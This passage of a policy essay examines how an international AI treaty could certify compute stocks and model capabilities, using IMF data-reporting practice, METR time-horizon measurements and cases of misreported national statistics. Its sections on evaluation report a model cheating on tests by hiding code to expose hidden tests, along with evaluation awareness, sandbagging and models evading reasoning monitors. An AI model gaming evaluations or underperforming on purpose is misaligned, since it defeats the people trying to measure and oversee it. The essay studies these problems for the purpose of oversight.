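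Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed at 70% of three-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less, so if a treaty used the 80% horizon, the figure for the same model would be a tenth as large.

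Much of the uncertainty comes from the human times. The March analysis estimates that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Those long tasks largely determine the figures for the strongest models.

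*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise METR's time horizons by 28 to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the growth rate is easier to certify than the level. However, a treaty threshold depends on the level.

The same multiple of time can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

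### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

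METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column compares the results with an invented treaty threshold of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Position relative to 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Probably below |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Probably above |
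| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

Each rule has a weakness. An attempt that succeeded by cheating does not show whether the model could do the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

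A treaty could settle the choice between the rows by fixing the scoring rule in advance. Even under the standard rule, however, the top of the interval is eight times the bottom, whereas the EU lets developers report training compute to within 30%. A certifier could say that this model's horizon was probably above five hours, but not whether it was above or below 24 hours.

### The same model with different software around it

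ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how few moves it needs. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses in September 2026. The model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

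With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. This raised Astra's score so much that it reached 96.7% even with its reasoning setting switched off. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting.

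ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and its Provider Adapter harness to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The foundation now publishes both scores with labels, as a statistician would want.

Labels only help if people read them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness mattered for the older model. The two settings were again the ones that retain reasoning and condense conversations.

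A treaty concerned with danger should probably use the higher score, because a malicious user would choose the better harness. But someone can write an even better harness after the certificate is issued, and the model would then score above its certified figure without having changed. The certificate should therefore name the harness and settings, and expire after a few months.

### Corrections, breaks in series and worn-out tests

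On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. Its software had included a term that made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR logged the correction on its website and published an explanation of the mistake, along with tests of other reasonable choices.

Those tests changed the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 more than the correction did. Its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. In another test, METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. A government could hardly accept new treaty duties based on a figure that can fall when the model does better.

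METR also created a break in the series when it adopted a larger set of tasks in January. It did not re-estimate most of the older models, so growth rates since 2019 are not directly comparable between the old and new versions. To recalculate earlier years, as national accountants do, a capability certifier would need access to the old models, so a treaty should require developers to keep them available.

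Test questions can also contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, fixed errors that had affected 42% of the questions in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Less than three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier and described this as the limit of what the test could measure.

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix bugs in real software, using automatic tests to check their fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for all 500 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI had picked problems that were likely to be faulty, but it would be about 16% even if the other 362 had no faulty tests. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

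A faulty answer key can keep a capable model's score below a threshold, and leaked questions can raise a weaker model's score above it. Before a test becomes part of a treaty, independent experts should solve a sample of its questions, and the certifier should keep some questions secret.

Even a sound test stops being useful once the best models score close to 100%. In May 2026, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A treaty body would have to replace its capability tests perhaps every year, run the old and new tests side by side for a while, and restate the threshold each time.

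### Which IMF practices carry over

METR already follows several practices that the IMF's standards encourage. It publishes its methods, data and analysis code, and keeps a dated list of changes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it showed the result before and after its staff's judgement about cheating, much as an Article IV report might disclose an override. A certifier should require both results whenever staff make such a judgement, along with the number of attempts they re-marked.

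METR has no release calendar for its estimates. It publishes one once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure, but it warns that its limited capacity leaves gaps. Its website at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without time horizons. Under the SDDS, a missing figure would count as late. Since METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, a treaty deadline of 30 days after the end of training seems feasible if the certifier has enough staff.

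The IMF comparison is weakest on who compiles the figures. A national statistical office has a budget, a legal mandate and the authority to request information. METR, which tests AI models, has about 30 people and depends mainly on private philanthropy, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

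The terms of access can also limit what the public learns. OpenAI had to approve METR's June post before publication. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but pointed out that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. It also said that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

In a later investigation, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most convincing, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The investigation also covered three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, which a national capability figure based only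 on released models would have missed.

The domestic laws that implement a treaty would therefore have to require developers to admit testers. Testers could still keep trade secrets from the public, but developers should not be able to veto the testers' conclusions.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

A precise capability figure can still be unfit for a treaty's purpose. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its estimates of how long people take to do them come from a small, biased group. METR acknowledges much of the first criticism. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs.

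Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' actual work than METR's chart implies, and finds that the gap is growing. The companies chose which data to release, but it is plausible that AI does worse in real work than the chart implies, because real research involves vague goals and incomplete information.

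METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that abilities a program can check kept improving exponentially, while models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

How much this gap matters for a treaty depends on the danger in question. Breaking into a computer system has a clear measure of success, so an automatically scored test may be a fair guide to whether a model can do it. Automating AI research also requires choosing what to study, so a time horizon based on coding tasks could make a model look closer to automating research than it is.

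### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas a shop's bread price doesn't change because a statistician walks in. Researchers call a model's ability to detect tests "evaluation awareness". METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to get better at telling when they are being evaluated or trained, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

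A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, even if its developer never meant to train it to. Test errors, whatever their cause, mostly understate a model's ability. A model that solves a hard task without cheating or having seen the answer has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or be hiding it. A certificate that a model is above a threshold is therefore stronger than one that it is below, but states will mostly want certificates that models are below it.

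Testers have some ways to look for sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using another AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which led METR to conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. This method works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR worries that further training could teach models to evade such monitoring. It praised OpenAI for not training models on how their reasoning looks, since such training would give them a reason to conceal their intentions.

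Testers can also briefly train a copy of the model on tasks similar to those in the test. If its score then rises far more than such brief training could explain, the model probably already had abilities that it did not show in the first test. This method requires much deeper access to the model than ordinary question-and-answer testing does.

### A capability without a territory

A chip is in one country at a time, but a trained model is a file of parameters that anyone who has it can copy. Suppose a company based in state A controls a model that it trained on rented chips in state B. Data centres in state B hold a copy, and companies in state C pay to use it. Each state could plausibly argue that the capability belongs to one of the others.

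The simplest rule is to assign a model to the state that has legal authority over its developer. This rule fails if the developer publishes the model's parameters, because every country then has the capability. If possession were enough to trigger heavier duties, one company could put every party to the treaty over the threshold by publishing a single model. If only the developer's home state took on the duties, another state could run a million copies of the model without taking on any.

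The IMF's manuals and data standards don't define residence for something that can be in every country at once, so it would probably be better to certify models individually and use national totals only for compute. The treaty could then base duties on both a model's certified score and how much compute a state's companies use to run it.

### Perplexity as a common measure

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a figure that avoids some of these problems. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and perplexity measures how well they do it, with lower values being better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models before the training that turns them into assistants. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, a model at 0.99 gives the correct next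 token a typical probability of 37%, and one at 0.80 gives it 45%.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor AI better. Perplexity has advantages for a certifier because it can be measured without timing people on tasks, using a harness or judging whether a model cheated, and scores should take longer to reach a ceiling.

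There has already been one comparison between companies. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported a figure of 0.819. The two companies' figures are directly comparable because both split text into tokens the same way. Other companies split it differently, so Microsoft suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead.

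Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure of capability, and OpenAI's post acknowledges several of them. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), they include differences in training and test data, the lack of a direct link to particular tasks, and the fact that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's graph illustrates the last point, with similar values for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 despite almost three years of progress between them. A state could therefore make large gains in capability without any change in its certified figure.

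OpenAI's test text is internal code, which other governments cannot inspect. A treaty body would need its own secret text that no developer had trained on. Even then, perplexity would work better as a warning that a model needs full testing than as the sole basis for a threshold.

### Proving which model was tested

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet, on OpenAI's computers. A tester working this way sees the model's outputs but not its weights, and has to trust the developer about which model produced them. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, although the answers were still OpenAI's own claims.

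Cryptography could provide better evidence. The developer would compute a fingerprint of the model's parameter file and deposit it with the certifier. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any parameter does. A server with a signing key built into its hardware would load the file, check the fingerprint, run the agreed tests and sign a statement of the score. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprint with those of the models running in data centres.

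The fingerprint would also have to cover the harness and settings, since Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from the same model. Developers adjust their models frequently, and every adjustment would produce a new fingerprint, so the treaty would need a rule on which changes require a new test. A developer could also submit a weak model while secretly running a stronger one, so the method depends on inspectors finding all the large data centres.

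Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that a model with a given fingerprint achieved a given score without revealing the model's parameters to anyone. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the test, so researchers have mostly tried the technique on small models.

Testing by public institutes has gone further in practice. In late 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, both then under earlier names, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies took part voluntarily. The institutes published their findings but did not certify that either model was safe or below a threshold.

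A treaty could have two institutes from different countries test the same fingerprinted model separately and publish both results. Laboratories that measure pollutants or blood samples routinely make similar comparisons to find out how much their results differ. If one institute measured a time horizon of 10 hours and the other measured 30, the certifier would know that it could not yet enforce a threshold of 20 hours.

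The institutes would also have to keep their test questions secret. When a tester sends secret tasks to a developer's computers, the developer can record them and use them in training. METR requires companies that host open models for its tests not to retain any data. A developer could instead bring its model to the institute, but few would hand over a file worth billions of dollars. Both sides might accept a sealed facility that they both guard and that neither the questions nor the model's parameters can leave.

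## Deciding who signs the certificate

Chip counts and test scores both leave room for judgement, so it matters who makes the final decision on them. At the IMF, a member's data goes through several stages before anyone rules on it, and the later decisions depend more on what governments want.

### From the country team to the Executive Board

In an Article IV consultation, a team from an area department, which covers one region of the world, grades the member's own figures. The Statistics Department tells the team what grades similar countries received, and the Strategy, Policy, and Review Department (the policy department below) checks that the report covers any serious gaps. The IMF's guidance of December 2025 also sets out who acts when a figure may breach Article VIII, Section 5.

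| Step | Who decides | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing up a doubt with the authorities | Area department, which must tell the legal, statistics and policy departments if the doubt remains after a month | Is the figure wrong? |
| Judging capacity | Area department, after consulting the statistics and policy departments and the authorities | Could the member have done better? |
| Setting the pace of the case | Policy department, after consulting the lawyers | How did the IMF handle similar cases? |
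| Reporting a breach | Managing Director, on the staff's recommendation | Has the member given a satisfactory explanation? |
| Ruling on the breach | Executive Board | Did the member break its duty, and what should follow? |

If the departments disagree about the pace, the question goes to the Managing Director and the deputies, as do disputes over country reports. *Enhancing Clarity of Key Elements in the Evolving Application* (Jannils and Wojnilower, 2024) lists management's tasks at that stage, which include mediating between departments and making "judgment calls".

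The early questions are mostly factual, but diplomacy starts before the Board is involved. Before formally demanding missing data, the Managing Director has to enlist the help of the Executive Director who represents the member. The Managing Director also has considerable discretion and does not have to inform the Board of a case that ends with the capacity defence. Since members get the benefit of any doubt, a Managing Director who wanted to avoid a quarrel could accept a weak excuse.

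The ruling is openly political, because governments choose the directors. Each director casts the votes of the countries he or she represents, and those votes depend mainly on quotas, the countries' financial subscriptions to the IMF. A finding of breach or a censure takes a simple majority of the votes cast, so neither the United States nor China, which has about 6%, could block one alone. But directors usually seek consensus and rarely hold a formal vote, which gives a large member more influence than its voting share alone would. The Board's decision on data breaches does not bar the accused member's director from voting.

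A compute treaty should separate the decision about whether a figure is correct from the decision about what to do if it is wrong, as the IMF does in its lending. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office counted 62 cases between 2000 and March 2015 in which countries had supplied incorrect data under a loan programme. The IMF treated 11 as trivial, granted waivers in 38 and required corrective action, usually early repayment, in only 13. Many of the waivers may have been sensible, for instance if the country had already corrected its policies, and the Board could be lenient without pretending that the figures were right.

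### Why staff soften their judgements

The 2016 evaluation attributed lenient data grades partly to the staff's wish to stay on good terms with the authorities. The team that grades a country's data also needs that country's officials to answer its questions and listen to its advice. A harsh grade can make officials less willing to do either, and staff rarely get into trouble for a lenient one.

In March 2016 the IMF's Board endorsed a recommendation to re-examine staff incentives in data management. Management's plan for carrying it out, *MIP in Response to the Board Endorsed Recommendations for the IEO Report* (2017), also covers a recommendation to clarify the limits of the IMF's responsibility for data quality. That recommendation was justified, since Jerven reports that outside users commonly believe figures in the IMF's main statistical database carry its "seal of approval".

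Greece is the evaluation's most striking example of IMF mildness. IMF staff congratulated the country on joining the SDDS in 2002, and a data module report in 2003 praised the professionalism of its statistical agencies. In 2004 it emerged that Greece had understated its budget deficits, but a 2006 IMF report still described the Greek budget process as giving assurances of the integrity of fiscal data. Staff did not publish a detailed list of failings until 2009, shortly before the government admitted the problem.

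The evaluators accepted that it is hard to find the truth when those in charge want to hide it, but thought that staff should have suspected a problem from a more thorough use of the IMF's own consistency checks. Staff may simply have trusted a euro-area government, so this does not prove that they were afraid of the Greek authorities. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, country teams tended to accept data from advanced economies without question and checked data from poorer countries more actively. That habit would be dangerous for compute, because the states with the most chips would probably also submit the most professional-looking returns.

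### The Doing Business affair

Pressure can also come from inside the certifying institution. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared about their rank, and some, including India's and Russia's, set targets for it.

In August 2020 the Bank suspended publication because of irregularities in the data. Its own review in December found that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have been 63rd instead of 62nd and Azerbaijan 28th instead of 34th. The United Arab Emirates' data also had irregularities, but its rank of 16th did not change.

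The Bank's directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published its report in September 2021. According to the report, a draft in 2017 showed China falling seven places to 85th while the Bank was negotiating a capital increase that needed China's support. The lawyers concluded that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressured the team, as had its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers. Staff first tested the effect of combining Hong Kong's data with the mainland's. They then changed several of China's inputs on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China stayed at 78th.

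Georgieva, who had become Managing Director of the IMF in 2019, rejected the findings about her and denied pressuring anyone. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the 2018 edition, said he had never felt pressured. The IMF's Board questioned Georgieva and the lawyers, and decided in October 2021 that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The World Bank had already abandoned the index on the day it published the law firm's report.

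Who pressed whom is still in dispute, but the Bank's own review supports the finding that staff changed data improperly. Small changes to a few inputs moved a country several places in the ranking, and a small change in compute figures can likewise move a state across a threshold. The experiment with Hong Kong resembles deciding whose territory a chip belongs to. A certifier should therefore keep a permanent record of every change made after the first draft, with the name of the person who asked for it, and should not negotiate its funding with a state whose figures it is assessing.

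### Complaints of uneven treatment

Argentina's charge of a double standard was one of many. In 2014 the IMF's evaluators reviewed a decade of their own work and counted 18 findings, across 10 evaluations, of a real or perceived lack of evenhandedness. The complaints concerned the depth of the IMF's analysis, countries' influence over it and the candour of its reports.

The IMF responded with a set of principles in 2016. Under these, staff should devote more resources to countries that pose greater risks, base their advice on objective analysis, and represent the authorities' views fairly. Under these principles, the IMF judges fairness mainly by the inputs to a review, such as the number of staff and the depth of their work. Many directors objected that they cared more about the advice itself, because they had complained that similar countries were getting different advice.

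Under its rules, the IMF promises similar treatment to members in "similar relevant circumstances", but almost any difference between two countries can count as relevant. The 2022 guidance even lets staff vary their approach to contentious issues. Jannils and Wojnilower point out that two similar countries could then get different advice solely because one government objects more. They conclude that the 2016 principles have had little success. Their evidence comes mostly from subjects like climate and gender, but the same loophole would be worse in a compute treaty, because every state near the threshold would have a reason to object.

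Treating states equally should be easier with compute, because the certifier has one main figure to judge and can apply the same tests to everyone. It could open a case whenever its own estimate exceeds any state's declaration by more than 20%. Staff would then not have to decide whether to open a case against a powerful member, though closing it honestly would still take courage.

### A powerful member with an understated stock

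The United States and China would have great influence over any such body. In a 2025 Epoch AI dataset, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power of large AI clusters and China about 15%, though the dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI chips. Both governments would probably demand seats on the governing board.

Suppose a leading member of that board declares 900,000 H100-equivalents, and the threshold for the heavier duties is one million. The certifier's staff find sites that draw 540 megawatts and aren't on any register. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, these sites could hold about 386,000 chips. If they do, the true total is almost 1.29 million, and the declaration is 30% too low. The state replies that the sites do ordinary computing and refuses to let inspectors in. Whether it avoids the heavier duties then depends largely on who signs the certificate.

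### Staff who certify subject to a veto

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not provide for a certified national total, but its decision rules could easily apply to one. Under those rules, the technical body would decide on the certificate, and either the United States or China, the Executive Council's first two members, could veto that decision. The Council's own decisions require consensus.

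In the test case, the staff refuse to certify 900,000 and the state vetoes the refusal. If the treaty keeps the previous certificate in force, the state stays below the threshold. The treaty could instead treat any state without a certificate as above the threshold, so the state would gain nothing from its veto. But a rival could then veto an honest state's certificate to have that state treated as above the threshold.

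The state could probably keep inspectors out too. Challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspicious site at another party's request, need the Council's approval by consensus. As the article on the Council is worded, that consensus includes the suspected state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the requesting state nor the suspected state votes.

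The veto would also influence the staff before anyone used it. The Council appoints the head of the technical body, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once, and a second term requires the support of both governments. The Council also adopts the budget, which its members fund. A Director-General might well ask the staff whether their estimate of 1.29 million was really certain enough to send.

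Scher and colleagues chose these rules deliberately. They argue that no agreement would work without both countries, and that each should keep checking the other with its own intelligence services, which can probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. If they are right, the rival power would know about the unregistered sites and could respond without a certificate. Smaller parties would lack this protection. The two powers might also tolerate each other's false totals if both wanted to stay below the threshold.

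### Staff whose findings are final

A treaty could instead let the staff's finding stand unless a panel of specialists found a fault in the method. The closest precedent is probably Eurostat, which can publish reservations about an EU government's deficit and debt figures and amend them if they break the accounting rules. It repeatedly expressed reservations about Greece's figures before 2010. After Greece set up a more independent statistical office, Eurostat accepted its figures without reservation from 2011 to 2015.

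Greece reported false figures for years despite Eurostat's reservations, partly because Eurostat had little power to examine the underlying accounts. The EU strengthened Eurostat's auditing powers in 2010. A certifier with final authority over a figure also needs access to the records behind it.

In the test case, no government can stop the staff from refusing the certificate, so the state appeals. It argues that its chips need 1.8 kilowatts each, not the staff's figure of 1.4. If the panel agrees, the unregistered sites could hold only 300,000 chips, but the total would still be 1.2 million. To bring the total below one million at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the state would have to show that more than 400 of the 540 megawatts are used for something other than AI. The panel could not settle that question of fact by reviewing the method, so the treaty should let the state reopen the finding at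 any time by admitting inspectors.

An appeal is still necessary because staff make mistakes. In April 2009 an IMF report overstated the ratio of foreign debt due for refinancing to reserves in several central and eastern European countries. Some of the published ratios were more than twice the true ones. The IMF corrected them, but the countries' authorities said the error had already damaged market confidence. A compute certifier could give a state two weeks to point out factual errors before publication, and then publish the exchange without the secret details.

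The head of the staff would also need protection. A long, non-renewable term, a budget fixed several years ahead and dismissal only for misconduct would remove the easiest ways of applying pressure. A powerful state could still threaten to leave, and the United States and China might never join a treaty that gave staff so much authority.

### Review by other countries' experts

Governments may find it easier to accept a verdict from one another's specialists. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, teams of experts nominated by governments reviewed industrialised countries' greenhouse gas inventories, and no expert reviewed their own country. If part of an inventory was missing or broke the guidelines, the team could calculate a cautious estimate to replace it. A compliance committee ruled on any disagreement.

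In April 2008 the committee found that Greece's system for compiling its inventory did not meet the rules, and suspended the country from the protocol's emissions trading. It restored Greece's rights in November, after Greece had fixed the system. But Greece was a small emitter with little power to retaliate, so the case is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat the United States or China.

Neutral reviewers would be hard to find for compute. Few countries have specialists who have run large AI data centres, and many of these specialists work for American or Chinese companies or depend on them for chips. In the test case, an expert from a country that imports the state's chips would have a reason to be cautious, and one from a rival country would have a reason to be harsh. The state might also refuse to show its chip register to people who work for foreign governments. The team would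 probably report only that it could not confirm the figure of 900,000, perhaps with a dissent. That result would be vaguer than the staff's, but harder for the state to dismiss if an expert from an allied country had signed it.

Peer reviewers would probably do better as the panel that hears appeals. They would need to see only the disputed evidence, and the certifier could choose them by lot from a list agreed in advance. The staff would sign the certificate, the panel could correct the method, and the governing board would decide how to respond to a false declaration.

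If governments insist on a political check, they could let the board overturn a certificate by a three-quarters majority. The accused state would have no vote, and the board would have to publish its reasons. The state with the 540 unexplained megawatts would then have to persuade most other governments to vote openly for a figure that both the staff and the panel had rejected.

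## Tying certified figures to an automatic trigger

If the certificate led only to advice, as an Article IV consultation does, governments would not argue for long about 540 unexplained megawatts. Under an automatic trigger, the outcome of that argument determines whether the state takes on the heavier duties, so a government has much more to gain from filing a false figure.

The reward for hiding chips is greatest just above the threshold. If the threshold is one million H100-equivalents, a state with 1,040,000 can avoid the heavier duties by hiding 4% of its chips. A state with 300,000 gains nothing by hiding 50,000, and a state with three million could hardly hide enough to fall below the threshold.

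There is some evidence that triggers distort official figures. A budget deficit above 3% of GDP can start a disciplinary procedure against an EU government. In *What Do Deficits Tell Us About Debt?* (2004), the economists Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found that the EU's budget rules led governments to lower their reported deficits through creative accounting. A government might record a payment to a loss-making state company as a purchase of shares. The payment then adds to its debt but not its deficit, so it is a warning sign when debt persistently grows by more than the reported deficit.

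### IMF loans and Senegal's hidden debt

IMF lending also has triggers. The IMF pays out most loans in instalments, and before each one the borrower's figures have to show that the country met agreed conditions, such as a ceiling on new debt, so a false figure can release money. According to *Carrots and Sticks*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, false figures became a serious problem only in the 1990s.

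The IMF's *Misreporting and Noncomplying Purchases in the General Resources Account* contains the main rules. If a country seems to have drawn money it was not entitled to, the Managing Director informs the country, consults it and reports to the Executive Board. The Board can ask for the money back, normally within 30 days, or grant a waiver. It normally grants a waiver only if the country missed a loan condition slightly or briefly, or has since adopted further policies to meet the loan's objectives. It always grants one in trivial cases. The repayment rule covers only money drawn in the four years before the Managing Director informed the country.

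The IMF's *Failure to Meet a Repurchase Expectation and Use of Fund's General Resources* (1985) bars a country that fails to repay from getting a new loan. The Board sometimes insists on repayment. According to Seneweb, it did so in 2002 with Tajikistan, which had received $31.6 million in 2000 without reporting arrears on two government guarantees.

Senegal is a much larger case. In 2024 a new government accused its predecessor of hiding debt, and the IMF suspended a $1.8 billion programme. Cyprus Mail's *Audit shows Senegal's previous government misreported key economic data* (2025) reports that the country's Court of Auditors put the 2023 deficit at 12.3% of GDP. The previous government had reported 4.9%.

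In March 2025 the IMF (2025) revised central government debt at the end of 2023 from 74.4% of GDP to 99.7%, to include hidden loans worth 25.3% of GDP. Deficits for 2019 to 2023 were on average 5.6 points of GDP higher than reported, or 28 points in total, which roughly matches the hidden loans. The March debt figure was still too low. By August, after an audit firm had reconciled the records, the figure for the same date was 111.0% (IMF, 2025).

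APA News' *Senegal IMF confirms auditor general's hidden debt claims* reports that the head of the IMF's mission called Senegal's misreporting "a very conscious decision to underestimate the debt stock". Bretton Woods Project's *Senegal's hidden debt sparks questions about IMF's oversight* (2025) notes that the IMF had run programmes in the country since 2019 and apparently noticed nothing. The IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on Senegal* says the IMF relies on data from country authorities. That is true, but a poor defence for a lender that ties its payments to those data. A compute certifier that worked only from a ministry's totals would be just as easy to deceive.

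The Board has been slow to rule. It received an informal briefing in October 2025. On 1 September 2026, IMF staff and Senegal agreed on a new $2.2 billion loan, and Senegal has to take corrective measures to support its request for a waiver, according to Africanews' *Senegal and IMF agree new $2.2 billion loan programme* (2026). Africanews' *Senegal president bypasses parliament to advance $2.2 billion IMF bailout* (2026) reports that the president signed a revised budget by decree on 19 November to help secure the loan, which still awaited final approval. There was no sign that the Board had decided on the waiver, 21 months after the auditors' report.

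The suspension came much faster than any ruling, because the IMF could just stop paying. It also hurt the government that had revealed the debt, even though its predecessor had hidden it. A compute treaty should therefore be lenient towards a reforming government only on the penalties for its predecessor's false figures. The heavier duties should apply as soon as the true stock is known.

Repayment is harder to copy, because a state that avoided the heavier duties for two years has already trained its models and can't undo that the way a borrower can return money. The treaty could instead require the state to hand over the records of every large training run from that period and submit the resulting models for testing. It could also bar new large runs until the state had done so. Copying the IMF's four-year limit would be a bad idea, because a government would benefit from hiding chips longer.

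### Argentina's growth-linked securities

In its debt restructurings of 2005 and 2010, Argentina issued securities with an automatic trigger based on official GDP. Cockerill's English court judgment in *Palladian v Republic of Argentina* quotes the three conditions for a payment in any year: real GDP had to exceed a level set in the contract, real growth had to exceed the contract's rate for that year, and total payments had to be below a cap.

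For 2013, the contract required a payment only if growth exceeded about 3.2%. Argentina's monthly activity index, which used 1993 prices, had shown growth of about 4.9%. In 2014 the government moved the base year from 1993 to 2004. The new series put 2013 growth at about 3.0%, and the government concluded that it owed nothing.

The lower figure may have been more accurate, since the IMF had demanded revised GDP figures by March 2014 and the old ones had overstated growth. Some investors nevertheless accused Argentina of calculating it in bad faith. The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* notes that the trial judge did not have to decide this, because the investors had already won on the wording of the contract.

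The contract contained a clause for converting its GDP path to a new base year. With a single fixed conversion ratio, the required growth rate would have stayed at 3.2%, and 3.0% would have missed it. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Commercial Court decides EUR 1.33 billion Argentina sovereign debt claim* (2023), the judge held that the clause required a separate adjustment each year, using the ratio between GDP in new prices and GDP in old prices. On the approximate figures above, the required growth becomes:

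1.032 × (1.030 / 1.049) − 1 ≈ 1.3%

Growth of 3.0% easily exceeds this. The yearly ratio cancels the effect of the new base year, so a payment is due whenever it would have been due under the old prices.

The court awarded the investors €1.33 billion, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal on 12 June 2024, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024). But a New York court held that six hedge funds' claims for $650 million for the same year were barred, according to *S&C Obtains Win Republic Argentina 650 Million Dispute Over GDP Linked Securities*, an announcement by the winning law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell.

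The English case ended more than nine years after December 2014, the date from which the court awarded interest. Lawyers had written a clause to cover a change of base year, but the parties still disagreed about the arithmetic. A compute treaty should include a worked numerical example for each conversion rule and send all disputes to the same body.

### Greece and the 3% limit

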